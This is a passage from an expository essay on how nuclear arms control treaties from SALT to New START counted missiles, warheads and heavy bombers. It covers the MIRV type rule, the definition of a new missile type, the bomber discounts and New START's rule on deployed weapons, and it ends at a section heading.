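The definition used the SS-19 as a measure without stating its launch-weight or throw-weight. Senator John Glenn pointed out at the hearing that the United States had given figures of 90,000 kilograms for launch-weight and 3,600 for throw-weight, and that the Soviets had not responded. He feared that the United States was repeating its mistake of 1972. McCrory answered that the figures were only the limits the United States would apply to its own new light missile, not a claim about the SS-19. The START I figure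 for the SS-19's throw-weight was about a fifth higher than the American one, though some of the difference may come from the way START I measured throw-weight. A treaty that uses an existing weapon as a measure should still record the agreed weight of that weapon.

### Unilateral statements and exact wording

A unilateral statement can also hurt the side that makes it. In April 1972 the United States announced how it would interpret the ABM Treaty's ban on testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against ballistic missiles. It exempted radars used for safety or measurement at a test range. In 1973 and 1974 it saw signs that the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. When the Americans raised this, the Soviets replied that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. Graybeal said they had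 cited the American statement, which he thought might have hurt the American case. The tracking stopped soon afterwards anyway.

The American statement against mobile ICBMs is harder to judge. During the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union tested the SS-16, which it might have put on mobile launchers. Graybeal thought the statement might have discouraged deployment but was not sure. SALT II replaced the statement with a Soviet commitment not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

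Statements of this kind are most useful when a government announces what it will do itself. Senator Jacob Javits gave the example of telling the Soviets before ratification that the United States would keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies. If the Soviets then ratified the treaty, they could hardly claim later that they had not known. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor on the commission, agreed. But a government that announces what the other side must do gets no promise in return. Graybeal also warned senators not to treat silence as consent, since a government that says nothing remains free to act later.

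Exact wording also has a drawback. Graybeal argued that both sides must agree on what they are limiting, but that too much detail can invite the other side to design around a rule. The Interim Agreement's ban on "deliberate concealment measures" gives his view some support. The ban listed no forbidden techniques, and the United States used it to complain when Soviet concealment increased in 1974. By early 1975 American analysts no longer saw the practice spreading. In 1977 the Soviet Union put a large net over a test silo, denied that the agreement applied, and later removed the net.

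General language worked for the ban on concealment because the Soviet Union had accepted the duty not to conceal, so only particular acts were in dispute. But it had refused the definition of a heavy missile. A limit of 70 cubic metres would have let Soviet engineers build right up to it, as Smirnov's question about 15½ percent implied, but it would have ruled out the SS-19. That is also why the Americans could not get the limit in 1972. They could have held out for a definition and risked leaving the summit without an agreement, or signed and told Congress plainly that the Soviet Union was free to build a larger missile.

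## Assigning warheads to missile types: SALT II and START I

The ceiling of 1,320 that Ford and Brezhnev agreed to at Vladivostok applied to launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and neither side could see which of the other's launchers those were. But each side could watch the other's flight tests. It could track the reentry vehicles by radar and pick up telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its own engineers during a test. SALT II used these tests to classify missiles that the other side could not inspect. If one missile of a type had flown with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them.

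### How the type rule worked

Under SALT II, a government could work out the other's total of MIRV launchers in four steps:

1. A missile type counts as MIRVed once its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner has also tested it with only one.
2. A launcher that contains or launches a MIRVed missile counts as a MIRV launcher.
3. Every other launcher of the same type also counts, whatever is inside it.
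4. All these launchers count toward the MIRV ceilings, except those that the owner uses only for testing and training.

At the signing, the two governments listed seven missile types that met the criterion. The American ones were the Minuteman III, the Poseidon and the Trident C-4 (later called the Trident I). The Soviet ones were the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 on land and the SS-N-18 on submarines. All four Soviet types had also flown with a single reentry vehicle, but an SS-18 silo counted as a MIRV launcher even if its missile carried one large warhead.

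The treaty also settled when a launcher changed category. A silo became a MIRV launcher as soon as construction work definitely showed that it was being converted, and a submarine's tubes did so when the boat first went to sea after conversion. Before a launcher could leave the MIRV category, the two sides had to agree on procedures in the Standing Consultative Commission. Launchers built or substantially rebuilt after the treaty took effect needed visible features showing whether they were for MIRVed missiles. Conversion programmes already under way in June 1979 were exempt.

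### Ceilings and caps

SALT II had four ceilings, each inside the one above it.

| What counted | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| All ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| MIRV launchers, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRV launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs | 1,200 |
| MIRV launchers for ICBMs | 820 |

Air-launched ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres also counted toward the top ceiling, and those with MIRVs counted toward the next two as well.

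The limit of 1,200 MIRV launchers was still in dispute when Carter met Gromyko in September 1977. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko offered 1,250. Carter held to 1,200 because it left room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles under the ceiling of 1,320. He saw these bombers as a balance for the Soviet Union's 308 heavy ICBMs, which the United States did not have. Gromyko confirmed that the limit of 308 heavy missiles would stay. The United States had 550 Minuteman III silos and 496 converted submarine tubes, a total of 1,046 MIRV launchers, well under the final limit of 1,200.

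If SALT II had limited only MIRV launchers, each side could have kept adding reentry vehicles to its missiles, and warhead numbers could have grown as they did after SALT I. The negotiators therefore also capped the number per missile. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more reentry vehicles than its owner had tested on it by 1 May 1979, which was seven for the Minuteman III, four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Submarine missiles of any type had a looser cap of fourteen, the most that either side had tested on one, so the United States could later put eight on the Trident C-4 although it had tested only seven.

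Two further rules closed loopholes in the caps. During a test, the parties counted every manoeuvre to aim and release a reentry vehicle as a release, even if the missile released nothing. Otherwise a country could have practised releasing twelve reentry vehicles while dropping only six. A country also could not fit an existing type of MIRVed ICBM with reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type, since lighter ones would leave room for more.

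The caps mattered most for the SS-18. The two governments later reported its throw-weight as 8,800 kilograms in the data they exchanged for START I. If half of that went to reentry vehicles weighing 200 kilograms each, the missile could carry 22, more than twice the cap.

SALT II's ceilings and caps together limited the growth of warheads, but still allowed the Soviet Union more than it already had. With ten reentry vehicles on each of 308 SS-18s and six on each of the other 512 MIRVed ICBMs permitted, the Soviet Union could have had 6,152 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs alone. By Norris and Cochran's estimate, all its missiles on land and at sea carried 6,003 at the end of 1979.

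### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

Soviet negotiators accepted most of the type rule in September 1976. Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1976), told Kissinger that the Soviet delegation in Geneva was now willing to count every launcher for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, but wanted separate treatment for two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

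The two fields had 180 launchers, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence suggested that some held SS-19s and others held SS-11s, which had no MIRVs, but Iklé wrote that there was "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegates said most of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs.

The United States could have accepted Soviet declarations about each silo, but it would then have had to detect if crews later replaced SS-11s with SS-19s, since the silos would look the same afterwards. The alternative was to count all 180 silos as MIRV launchers. That would use up more than a fifth of the Soviet allowance of 820, although most of the silos held single-warhead missiles, according to the Soviet delegates.

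Gromyko told Carter in September 1977 that the Americans had "artificially contrived" the question. He argued that MIRV launchers had distinctive features that American satellites could observe. He then gave way and agreed that every ICBM launcher in the two areas would count toward the 820. He called the decision painful and tied it to Carter's assurance that there would be no extra limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. The treaty names both areas and counts all their ICBM launchers in the MIRV totals.

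Naming the places let the two governments settle the count without agreeing on whether a silo holding an SS-11 was of the same type as one holding an SS-19. But once a silo counted as MIRVed whatever it held, the Soviet Union gained nothing under the treaty by leaving a single-warhead missile in it. To prevent similar cases, the treaty required future MIRV launchers to look different from others, which put the burden on whoever built or rebuilt the launcher.

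### What made a missile new

A type rule also needs a way to tell one type from another. Otherwise, a country could develop a new missile, call it an improved version of an old one and keep the old classification. SALT II allowed each side to flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. To close this loophole, the treaty defined "new" by physical measurements.

Under SALT II, an ICBM was a new type if it differed in certain ways from the ICBMs that either side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. It was new if it had a different number of stages, if any stage used solid instead of liquid propellant or the reverse, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent. A version of a 40,000-kilogram missile could therefore weigh up to 42,000 kilograms and remain the same type. Because the comparison was always with missiles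 tested by May 1979, a country could not develop a much larger missile through a series of five percent increases. A side could reduce a missile's weight by more than five percent without creating a new type if it did so by carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, and less fuel to go with them.

The treaty also had to keep each side from developing several missile types under its allowance for one new type. Every missile of the new type had to have the same number of stages and the same propellants as the first one launched. Size and weight could vary during early tests, but after the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, they could not change by more than five percent. Over the last twelve launches up to that point, they could not vary by more than ten percent. The missile could carry no more than ten reentry vehicles, and no more than the number tested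 on it by the same deadline.

The United States had wanted a stricter rule. In 1977 Carter asked for an end to testing of all new ICBMs, apart from a few exceptions that the two sides might name. Gromyko would ban only new ICBMs with MIRVs, and only for three years. Carter objected that observers could not be sure during a test whether a new missile carried one warhead or several. Gromyko was surprised. According to the American notes, he asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" Carter explained that a country could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs already tested on another missile. The limit of one new type applied with or without MIRVs, so the sides did not have to settle whether each new missile would carry them.

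### The SS-25

The Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one new type, but it also tested the mobile, single-warhead SS-25. American officials called the SS-25 a second new type, which SALT II prohibited, while Soviet officials called it a modernised version of the SS-13, which had entered service in 1968. The SS-13 and SS-25 were both three-stage, solid-fuel missiles, so the dispute was about size and weight, particularly throw-weight.

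Throw-weight is hard for an outsider to measure, and the five percent tolerance was only 50 kilograms for a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. As with the SS-19, SALT II recorded no agreed weights for the SS-13, so each side had to rely on its own figures. The American figures had to come from tests made years before the treaty.

Telemetry, the radio signals from missile tests, could have helped, but the treaty let each side encrypt it unless doing so impeded verification. The treaty did not specify which measurements the other side needed, so the country running the test in effect decided how much to reveal.

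Data that the Soviet Union supplied for START I tend to support the American charge. They give a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, which is two-thirds more. START I had its own method of measuring throw-weight, so these figures don't prove that the Soviet Union broke the SALT II rule. But the gap is more than ten times the tolerance, so a difference in method would have to be very large to account for it.

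The Soviet position that the SS-25 was a version of an existing type also subjected the missile to another SALT II restriction. If a missile of an existing type carried a single reentry vehicle and had a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. With a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, that meant a reentry vehicle of at least 500 kilograms. The rule was meant to keep a country from putting one light warhead on a missile that had room for several and adding the others later.

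The dispute helped end American observance of SALT II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan cited the SS-25 and Soviet encryption when he abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986. Even if the two countries had ratified the treaty, it would have expired at the end of 1985. Reagan also rejected the agreement more broadly. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that American decisions would depend on the Soviet threat and not on "a flawed SALT II Treaty". A better definition of a new type probably would not have saved the treaty, but it would have deprived him of one of his main charges.

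### START I gives each type a number

SALT II sorted launchers into those with MIRVs and those without. A silo holding a missile with three warheads counted the same toward the MIRV ceiling as a silo holding one with ten. START I, signed twelve years later, attributed a number of warheads to each missile type and limited the total.

For existing missile types, the two governments listed the number of warheads assigned to each one in a data memorandum attached to START I. They had agreed on almost all of these numbers at their December 1987 summit. The exception was the SS-N-18, whose number fell from seven to three after the Soviet Union said it had removed the other warheads from every missile of the type. The table compares the START I numbers with the most warheads each type had carried in tests by the time the two governments signed SALT II.

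| Missile type | Most reentry vehicles tested by May 1979 | Warheads attributed in START I |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I (C-4) | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 3 |

START I attributed fewer warheads to the Minuteman III and the Poseidon than they had carried in tests. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three, and had promised in SALT II not to. Counting by test records would have attributed 3,500 warheads to the 500 Minuteman IIIs it had in 1990, whereas the agreed number of three per missile gave 1,500. For existing missiles, the two governments negotiated a number for each type that was closer to what it usually carried.

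The ceilings applied to the sums of these numbers. The limits tightened in three phases after the treaty entered into force, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*.

| Deadline | Delivery vehicles | All attributed warheads | Warheads attributed to ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 5 years | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 7 years | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

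START I's final limits included sublimits of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. In *New START*, Pifer (2010) attributes the mobile limit to an American concern that Moscow would deploy hundreds of mobile missiles.

Under START I, a silo that had contained a missile of a given type counted as a launcher for that type. If a country converted the silo for a different type, it had to make the silo incapable of launching the old one. These rules would have made it much harder to repeat the ambiguity at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where one kind of silo might have held either of two types of missile.

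### Numbers for missiles that did not exist yet

The negotiators could not agree in advance on numbers for future missiles, so they relied on flight tests again. A new type would be counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had tested it with. As in SALT II, each release manoeuvre counted as a reentry vehicle even if the missile released nothing.

That left an obvious way to cheat within the rules. A country could build a missile able to carry eight reentry vehicles, test it with two, and have it count as two. START I therefore set a minimum, known informally as the 40 percent rule:

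minimum warheads = (0.40 × throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on the type), rounded down

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* gives the example of a new ICBM with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms, whose lightest reentry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, or 4.4 times the weight of that reentry vehicle, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads. It would still count as carrying four if tested with only two, but would count as carrying six if tested with six.

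The Soviet Union demanded the 40 percent figure. Some of its less efficient designs might have used less than the usual half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, and it did not want the formula to count warheads they could not carry. A 50 percent rule would have counted five warheads on the missile in the example instead of four.

The rule had an exception for missiles whose front section had a fundamentally new design and carried several reentry vehicles. For these, the two sides would discuss in a joint commission whether the formula applied, and until they agreed, only the test record counted. Each side could have no more than two such missile types.

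START I also defined a new type of missile, with wider tolerances than SALT II's for most measurements. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different propellant, if its launch-weight or length changed by ten percent or more, or if the diameter of its first stage changed by five percent or more. An increase in throw-weight of at least 21 percent also made a missile new, but only if the length of its first stage changed by at least five percent.

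START I's wider tolerances reflect a change in what each side stood to gain from having a missile classed as new or existing. Under SALT II, a country that had used its one permitted new type wanted its next missile to count as an existing type. START I allowed new light missiles but did not let a country raise the number of warheads attributed to an existing type. According to Pifer, this was meant to keep either side from putting several warheads on an existing single-warhead missile; it would have to build a new type instead. A country that wanted more warheads on a missile therefore wanted the missile to count as new, and the wider tolerances meant that small changes were not enough to qualify.

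START I listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types. Their Soviet designations, RS-12 and RS-12M, still reflected Moscow's claim that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13. The designations no longer mattered much, because the treaty counted each missile as carrying one warhead.

### Counting the American missile force

The American missile force of September 1990 shows how the rule converts a number of missiles into a warhead total. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* and an earlier table from the association give the number of missiles and the attributed totals.

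| Missile | Deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Minuteman III | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Poseidon | 192 | 10 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| Trident II | 96 | 8 | 768 |
| Total | 1,672 | | 8,210 |

Heavy bombers, which had their own rules, added 2,353 and brought the total to 10,563.

A Soviet analyst could reproduce the missile total without anyone opening a missile. The analyst needed only the number of launchers of each type, which satellites could largely supply, and the agreed number of warheads for each type.

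The rule also gave a country that had to reduce its count good reason to retire the missiles with the most attributed warheads first. To meet the limit of 4,900 missile warheads, the United States had to remove 3,310 from its count. Between September 1990 and July 2001, it removed from its count 449 Minuteman IIs, which lowered the total by 449, and 176 Poseidons, which lowered it by 1,760. Silos and tubes had counted much the same under SALT I, but a Poseidon now counted ten times as much as a Minuteman II.

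### What the method gains and loses

The main advantage of a type rule is that it needs few inspections. Under START I, inspectors at missile bases confirmed that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to its type. This limit applied to each missile separately, so a single missile over the limit would have been a violation, and even a small sample was informative. To check the total of the actual loads on hundreds of missiles, inspectors would need to know how the load varied from one missile to the next.

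A ballistic missile could carry fewer warheads than its attributed number but could not legally carry more, so the treaty total was an upper limit on the warheads the other side had deployed on its missiles. A government worried about a surprise attack would rather overestimate that number than underestimate it.

These rules give a country little or no credit for loading fewer warheads than the treaty attributes to its missiles. In State Department data for January 2009, the 336 American Trident II missiles counted as 2,688 warheads, eight for each, although most or all of them carried fewer. If the Navy had loaded an average of four, the missiles would have carried 1,344 warheads but still counted as 2,688. START I let each side lower the number attributed to some missile types, within limits, but removing warheads beyond those limits did not reduce the count. By 2009 the whole American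 force counted as more than 5,900 warheads, when the country deployed about 2,200.

The attributed number is misleading for a government that cares about how many warheads the other side's missiles carry today, but one that cares about what the other side could load in a crisis may prefer it, since a missile with four warheads and four empty places can be refilled. The Soviet position on Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in 1976 illustrates the first view, and the American insistence on counting every silo there illustrates the second. The American view was better suited to a treaty without inspectors, because the Soviet Union could have changed what was in a silo much faster than the two governments could have renegotiated the ceiling.

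A type rule also depends on flight tests that the other side can observe and interpret, and a mistake about a test applies to every missile of the type. Misjudging one silo at Pervomaysk would have changed the count by one launcher. If the United States had failed to notice that the Soviet Union had tested a missile with ten reentry vehicles instead of six, it would have undercounted a force of 300 such missiles by 1,200 warheads.

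To protect this knowledge, SALT II included a rule on encryption and a ban on concealing which missile belonged with which launcher during tests. START I went further and, with limited exceptions, barred both sides from encrypting telemetry. This openness reveals more about whichever side is testing new missiles. By 2010 Russia was developing two, the Bulava and the Topol-M, while the United States planned to keep its Minuteman IIIs and Trident IIs for another 20 to 30 years. Russian officials complained that American analysts would learn a great deal from Russian tests, while Russia would learn little from tests of American missiles it had already watched many times.

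## Counting heavy bombers at a discount

The 2,353 warheads that START I attributed to American bombers in September 1990 were a much rougher figure than the 8,210 it attributed to missiles. A ballistic missile sits loaded in its silo or tube for long periods, so the number agreed for its type stays fairly close to what it carries. A bomber's load changes with the mission. A B-52 can carry cruise missiles, bombs or both, and on an ordinary day it now carries no nuclear weapons, because both countries keep them in bunkers. Cruise missiles are also hard to identify. The foreword to Huisken's monograph on cruise missiles in SALT II points out that outsiders cannot reliably determine a missile's range or warhead type from its appearance, its tests or the aircraft that carries it.

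American officials also thought that a bomb should count for less than a missile warhead. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, and its commanders can call it back. It must also get past air defences, which no treaty limited, whereas the ABM Treaty had nearly eliminated defences against missiles. A bomber is therefore a poor weapon for a surprise attack. Pifer writes that this is why the United States sought preferential treatment for bombers for some 40 years. The United States also had far more bombers than the Soviet Union did.

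### One bomber, one unit in SALT II

SALT I left bombers out. SALT II counted each heavy bomber as one delivery vehicle toward its ceiling of 2,400, the same as a missile silo or a submarine launch tube. The United States declared 573 heavy bombers at the signing in June 1979 and the Soviet Union declared 156, according to data reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists.

The treaty listed four existing types of heavy bomber, the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. It also covered future types that could do the same job, and any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The two governments could not agree on the Backfire, a newer Soviet bomber, and left it out of the count. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about it and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States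 was entering the treaty on the basis of those commitments.

A bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles also counted toward the ceiling of 1,320 that covered launchers for MIRVed missiles. A type rule applied here too, so one such bomber could make every aircraft of its type count toward that ceiling. The United States had three bombers with this equipment at the signing and did not want them to determine how hundreds of others counted.

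The treaty made an exception for aircraft with "functionally related observable differences". The treaty text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), defines these as observable features that indicate whether an airplane can perform a given mission. The other side had to be able to verify them by satellite or other national technical means. An aircraft built without a bomb bay would have such a difference, but a new coat of paint would not qualify because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can do. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that they would not count as bombers.

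The requirement was looser for the four existing types. A B-52 without cruise missiles needed only an externally observable difference from a B-52 with them, even if the difference had nothing to do with carrying missiles. This was cheaper for the owner but gave the other side less information, because a purely visual marker shows only how the owner has classified an aircraft. A functional one also shows that the owner would have to rebuild the aircraft before using it differently.

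SALT II limited how many long-range cruise missiles bombers could carry, but it did not count the weapons aboard them. No bomber of an existing type could carry more than 20 of these missiles, and the average across all bombers equipped with them could not exceed 28. The higher average left room for a future aircraft with a larger load. For example, a side with 60 B-52s carrying 20 missiles each could have added 60 new aircraft carrying 36 each. A side that used its full allowance of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles could still have had 120 bombers with cruise missiles under the ceiling of 1,320. At 20 missiles each, those bombers would have carried 2,400 cruise missiles but counted as only 120 units under the ceiling.

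### The bargaining over START

START I would limit warheads, so the negotiators had to decide how many each bomber would count as. In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 6,000 "nuclear charges", which would have included the bombs and short-range missiles on American bombers, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview that the Soviets wanted every bomber weapon to count the same as a missile warhead. The Americans refused because their bombers needed those weapons to get through Soviet air defences.

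The two sides came closer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Paul Nitze led the American experts and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, led the Soviet ones. According to the Soviet minutes, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986, Record of Conversations* (1986), Nitze was willing to count every heavy bomber as a delivery vehicle and to limit cruise missiles, but not to count bombs or short-range missiles. Akhromeyev said that bombers with cruise missiles were no less destabilising than other weapons, because their missiles could fly 2,500 kilometres, which made them no less capable than ICBMs. He accepted that bombers carrying only bombs could be counted differently, as long as they were still counted.

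Rowny's account of the offer is more precise. He recalled that Akhromeyev suggested counting a bomber carrying only bombs as one weapon within the 6,000 limit, and that this was "entirely satisfactory to us". Rowny had discussed the idea with two Soviet officials the month before, and had also proposed to them that all the cruise missiles on a bomber count as one warhead. He remembered START as adopting his proposals, but on cruise missiles the Americans had to accept a much smaller discount.

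Nitze and Akhromeyev also disagreed about whether a side could exchange bomber weapons for missile warheads. Nitze wanted no more than 4,500 of the 6,000 on missiles. Akhromeyev wanted each side to choose its own mix, and said that the Soviet Union would build far fewer than the 350 bombers Nitze proposed to allow. START I's compromise was a limit of 4,900 missile warheads, which left 1,100 of the 6,000 that a country could use only for bombers.

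### Ten, eight or one in START I

START I counted a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. It counted an American bomber equipped for such missiles as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. The treaty allowed the American bomber to carry up to 20 of these missiles and the Soviet one up to 16, twice the number counted.

The Soviet side worried about how many weapons this would leave uncounted, so the treaty limited the discount to the first 150 American carriers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional carrier counted as the largest number of cruise missiles that any bomber of its type and variant was equipped to carry. For example, 160 B-52Hs equipped for 20 missiles each would have counted as 1,700 warheads (150 × 10 + 10 × 20), although they could carry 3,200. The two thresholds made the possible undercount about equal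 for the two sides. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* puts it at 1,500 missiles for the United States (150 × 10) and 1,440 for the Soviet Union (180 × 8).

Since a carrier counted for up to ten times as much as another bomber, each side needed to be able to tell them apart. START I kept the type rule, under which one bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles made all bombers of its type count as carriers unless the others were distinguishable. Each side had to keep the two kinds at separate air bases and store its long-range nuclear cruise missiles at least 100 kilometres from any base for bombers that were not supposed to carry them. A country could still have cheated, but only by moving missiles, aircraft or both, which was easier to notice than a change in a bomb bay's contents.

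### One warhead for every bomber

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no agreed counting rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the United States counted the weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were loaded on the planes. The American definition affected where the weapons were kept, because moving them away from the bombers took them out of the count. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in March 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years.

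New START counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, with or without cruise missiles. For missiles it counted the reentry vehicles aboard, but the same method would have given zero for a bomber, so the negotiators chose a number that the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary. Kristensen also reports that, according to American officials, the United States had wanted to count real bomber weapons but Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers. If so, the two sides had reversed their positions from the 1980s, when Moscow wanted to count every weapon and Washington refused.

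Kristensen estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads in 2010, of which the rule would count only about 1,650. Russia had about 2,600, of which the rule would count about 1,740. By this estimate, the rule left out about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones, so Russia, which had refused the inspections, gained nearly twice as much from it.

### The same bombers under two treaties

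Counting one force under both treaties shows the size of the discount. Suppose the United States has 40 B-52Hs equipped for 20 long-range cruise missiles each, and 20 other bombers that can each carry 16 bombs but no such missiles. Kristensen also mentions the 36 bombers at Engels, a Russian base near Saratov. The last row of the table assumes that each of these 36 carries 16 cruise missiles, the maximum load.

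| Force | START I count | New START count | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 US cruise missile carriers | 400 | 40 | 800 |
| 20 US bombers with bombs only | 20 | 20 | 320 |
| US total | 420 | 60 | 1,120 |
| 36 Russian cruise missile carriers | 288 | 36 | 576 |

START I counted 38 percent of the weapons that American heavy bombers could carry, and New START counts 5 percent. The difference comes entirely from the bombers that carry cruise missiles, since both treaties count a bomber with only bombs as one warhead. The last column shows how many weapons the bombers could carry, which may be more than a country owns.

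### Whether the discount makes sense

Defenders of the discount argue that a treaty should count less dangerous weapons less heavily against its limits. When a country must give up warheads, they reason, both sides are better off if it gives up fast missiles before slow bombers. START I was consistent with this reasoning because its separate limit on missile warheads kept a country from using the allowance it saved on bombers to deploy more missiles.

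New START dropped that separate limit, which weakens the argument. The 60 American bombers in the example count as 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, leaving 1,490 for missiles, compared with 430 if the bombers had counted at full capacity. As Kristensen pointed out, a country can put the warheads it saves through the bomber rule on ballistic missiles, which the discount was supposed to discourage.

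The other main defence, which Pifer makes, is that counting actual loads would not work for bombers, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on them and a true count would require inspectors to enter the bunkers. This is a good reason to attribute a fixed number to each bomber, but it doesn't explain why the number should be one. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, which he gave as a mid-range load for American and Russian bombers. Either number would have been as easy to verify as one. At twelve each, the 60 bombers would have counted as 720 warheads, nearly half of the New START limit, and both governments would have had to make much deeper cuts elsewhere.

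Critics also say that the discount steers countries toward bombers. In 1990 The Washington Post reported that START's "deliberate undercounting of bomber weapons" would leave room for 1,633 new short-range attack missiles, at least 1,200 advanced cruise missiles and thousands of new bombs. START I did create this incentive, because it counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead whether it carried one bomb or sixteen. But there is little sign that the incentive had much effect. By 2010 the United States had retired its advanced cruise missile. Pifer expected the country to keep only a small number of B-52s for nuclear missions under New START and to convert its other bombers to conventional use. In 1979 it had declared 573 heavy bombers.

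The complaint that the rule hides weapons is stronger, especially as a criticism of how governments described the treaty. The White House said that New START's limit was 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200. Kristensen calculated that, because each bomber counted as one warhead, each country could deploy about as many strategic warheads as before. He still wanted both countries to ratify the treaty, mainly for its inspections. He went too far in writing that it "essentially removes strategic bombers from arms control", since every deployed nuclear bomber counted toward the limit of 700 deployed delivery vehicles.

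Each government could also correct for the discount in its own planning, because it knew how many bombers the other side had and roughly how much each could carry, and could work out the largest possible load. But it could not work out how many weapons were in the bunkers, and the treaty did not help with that.

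## Counting the warheads on deployed missiles: New START

For missiles, New START dropped START I's rule of counting warheads by missile type. Under Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), each deployed missile counted as the number of reentry vehicles it actually carried. Two Trident II missiles on the same submarine could count as three and five warheads, whereas START I had counted each as eight.

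The United States had a practical reason to want this, because the Navy loaded different numbers of warheads on its Trident IIs. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen estimated that the Navy had 288 of these missiles deployed in February 2011 with about 1,152 warheads, an average of four each. Counted at eight each, they would have totaled 2,304 warheads, far above the new limit of 1,550 for the whole force.

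Every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted, even one with a conventional warhead. Pifer explains that this rule spared the two sides the much more intrusive inspections needed to tell nuclear warheads from conventional ones. Decoys and ballast did not count, but the host had to show inspectors that they were not nuclear.

### What "deployed" meant

New START had three limits, which took effect in February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force. Each country could choose its own mix of weapons within those limits.

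| Limit | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 | Reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, plus one warhead for each deployed heavy bomber |
| 700 | Deployed missiles and deployed heavy bombers |
| 800 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, both deployed and non-deployed |

A missile counted as deployed if it was in or on a launcher meant for operational use, and a launcher counted as deployed if it held such a missile. If a crew removed the missile, even for maintenance, both became non-deployed, and the owner had to notify the other side within five days. Launchers for testing and training always counted as non-deployed. A bomber counted as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production plant.

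This was a change from START I, which counted a silo as loaded even while its missile was away. Suppose an American submarine with 24 missiles, each carrying four warheads, went in for an overhaul. Once the Navy unloaded it, the U.S. count would fall by 24 missiles and 96 warheads until the submarine returned to service. Kristensen (2015), in *The Complex Game of Counting U.S. and Russian 'Warheads'*, notes that the totals varied from week to week for this reason. A small change between two reports was therefore weak evidence of a country's plans.

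The 800 limit included empty launchers. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of launchers empty, outside the count of 700, and filled them in a crisis. The two presidents had agreed on only two limits in July 2009, and the negotiators added the third to prevent this. The submarine's 24 tubes left the count of 700 during the overhaul but still counted toward the 800.

The treaty did not cap the number of missiles outside their launchers, but each missile had a unique identifier, usually its serial number. A missile was allowed only at listed facilities or in transit between them for up to 30 days, so if one side spotted a missile anywhere else, it had found a violation.

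### How an inspection worked

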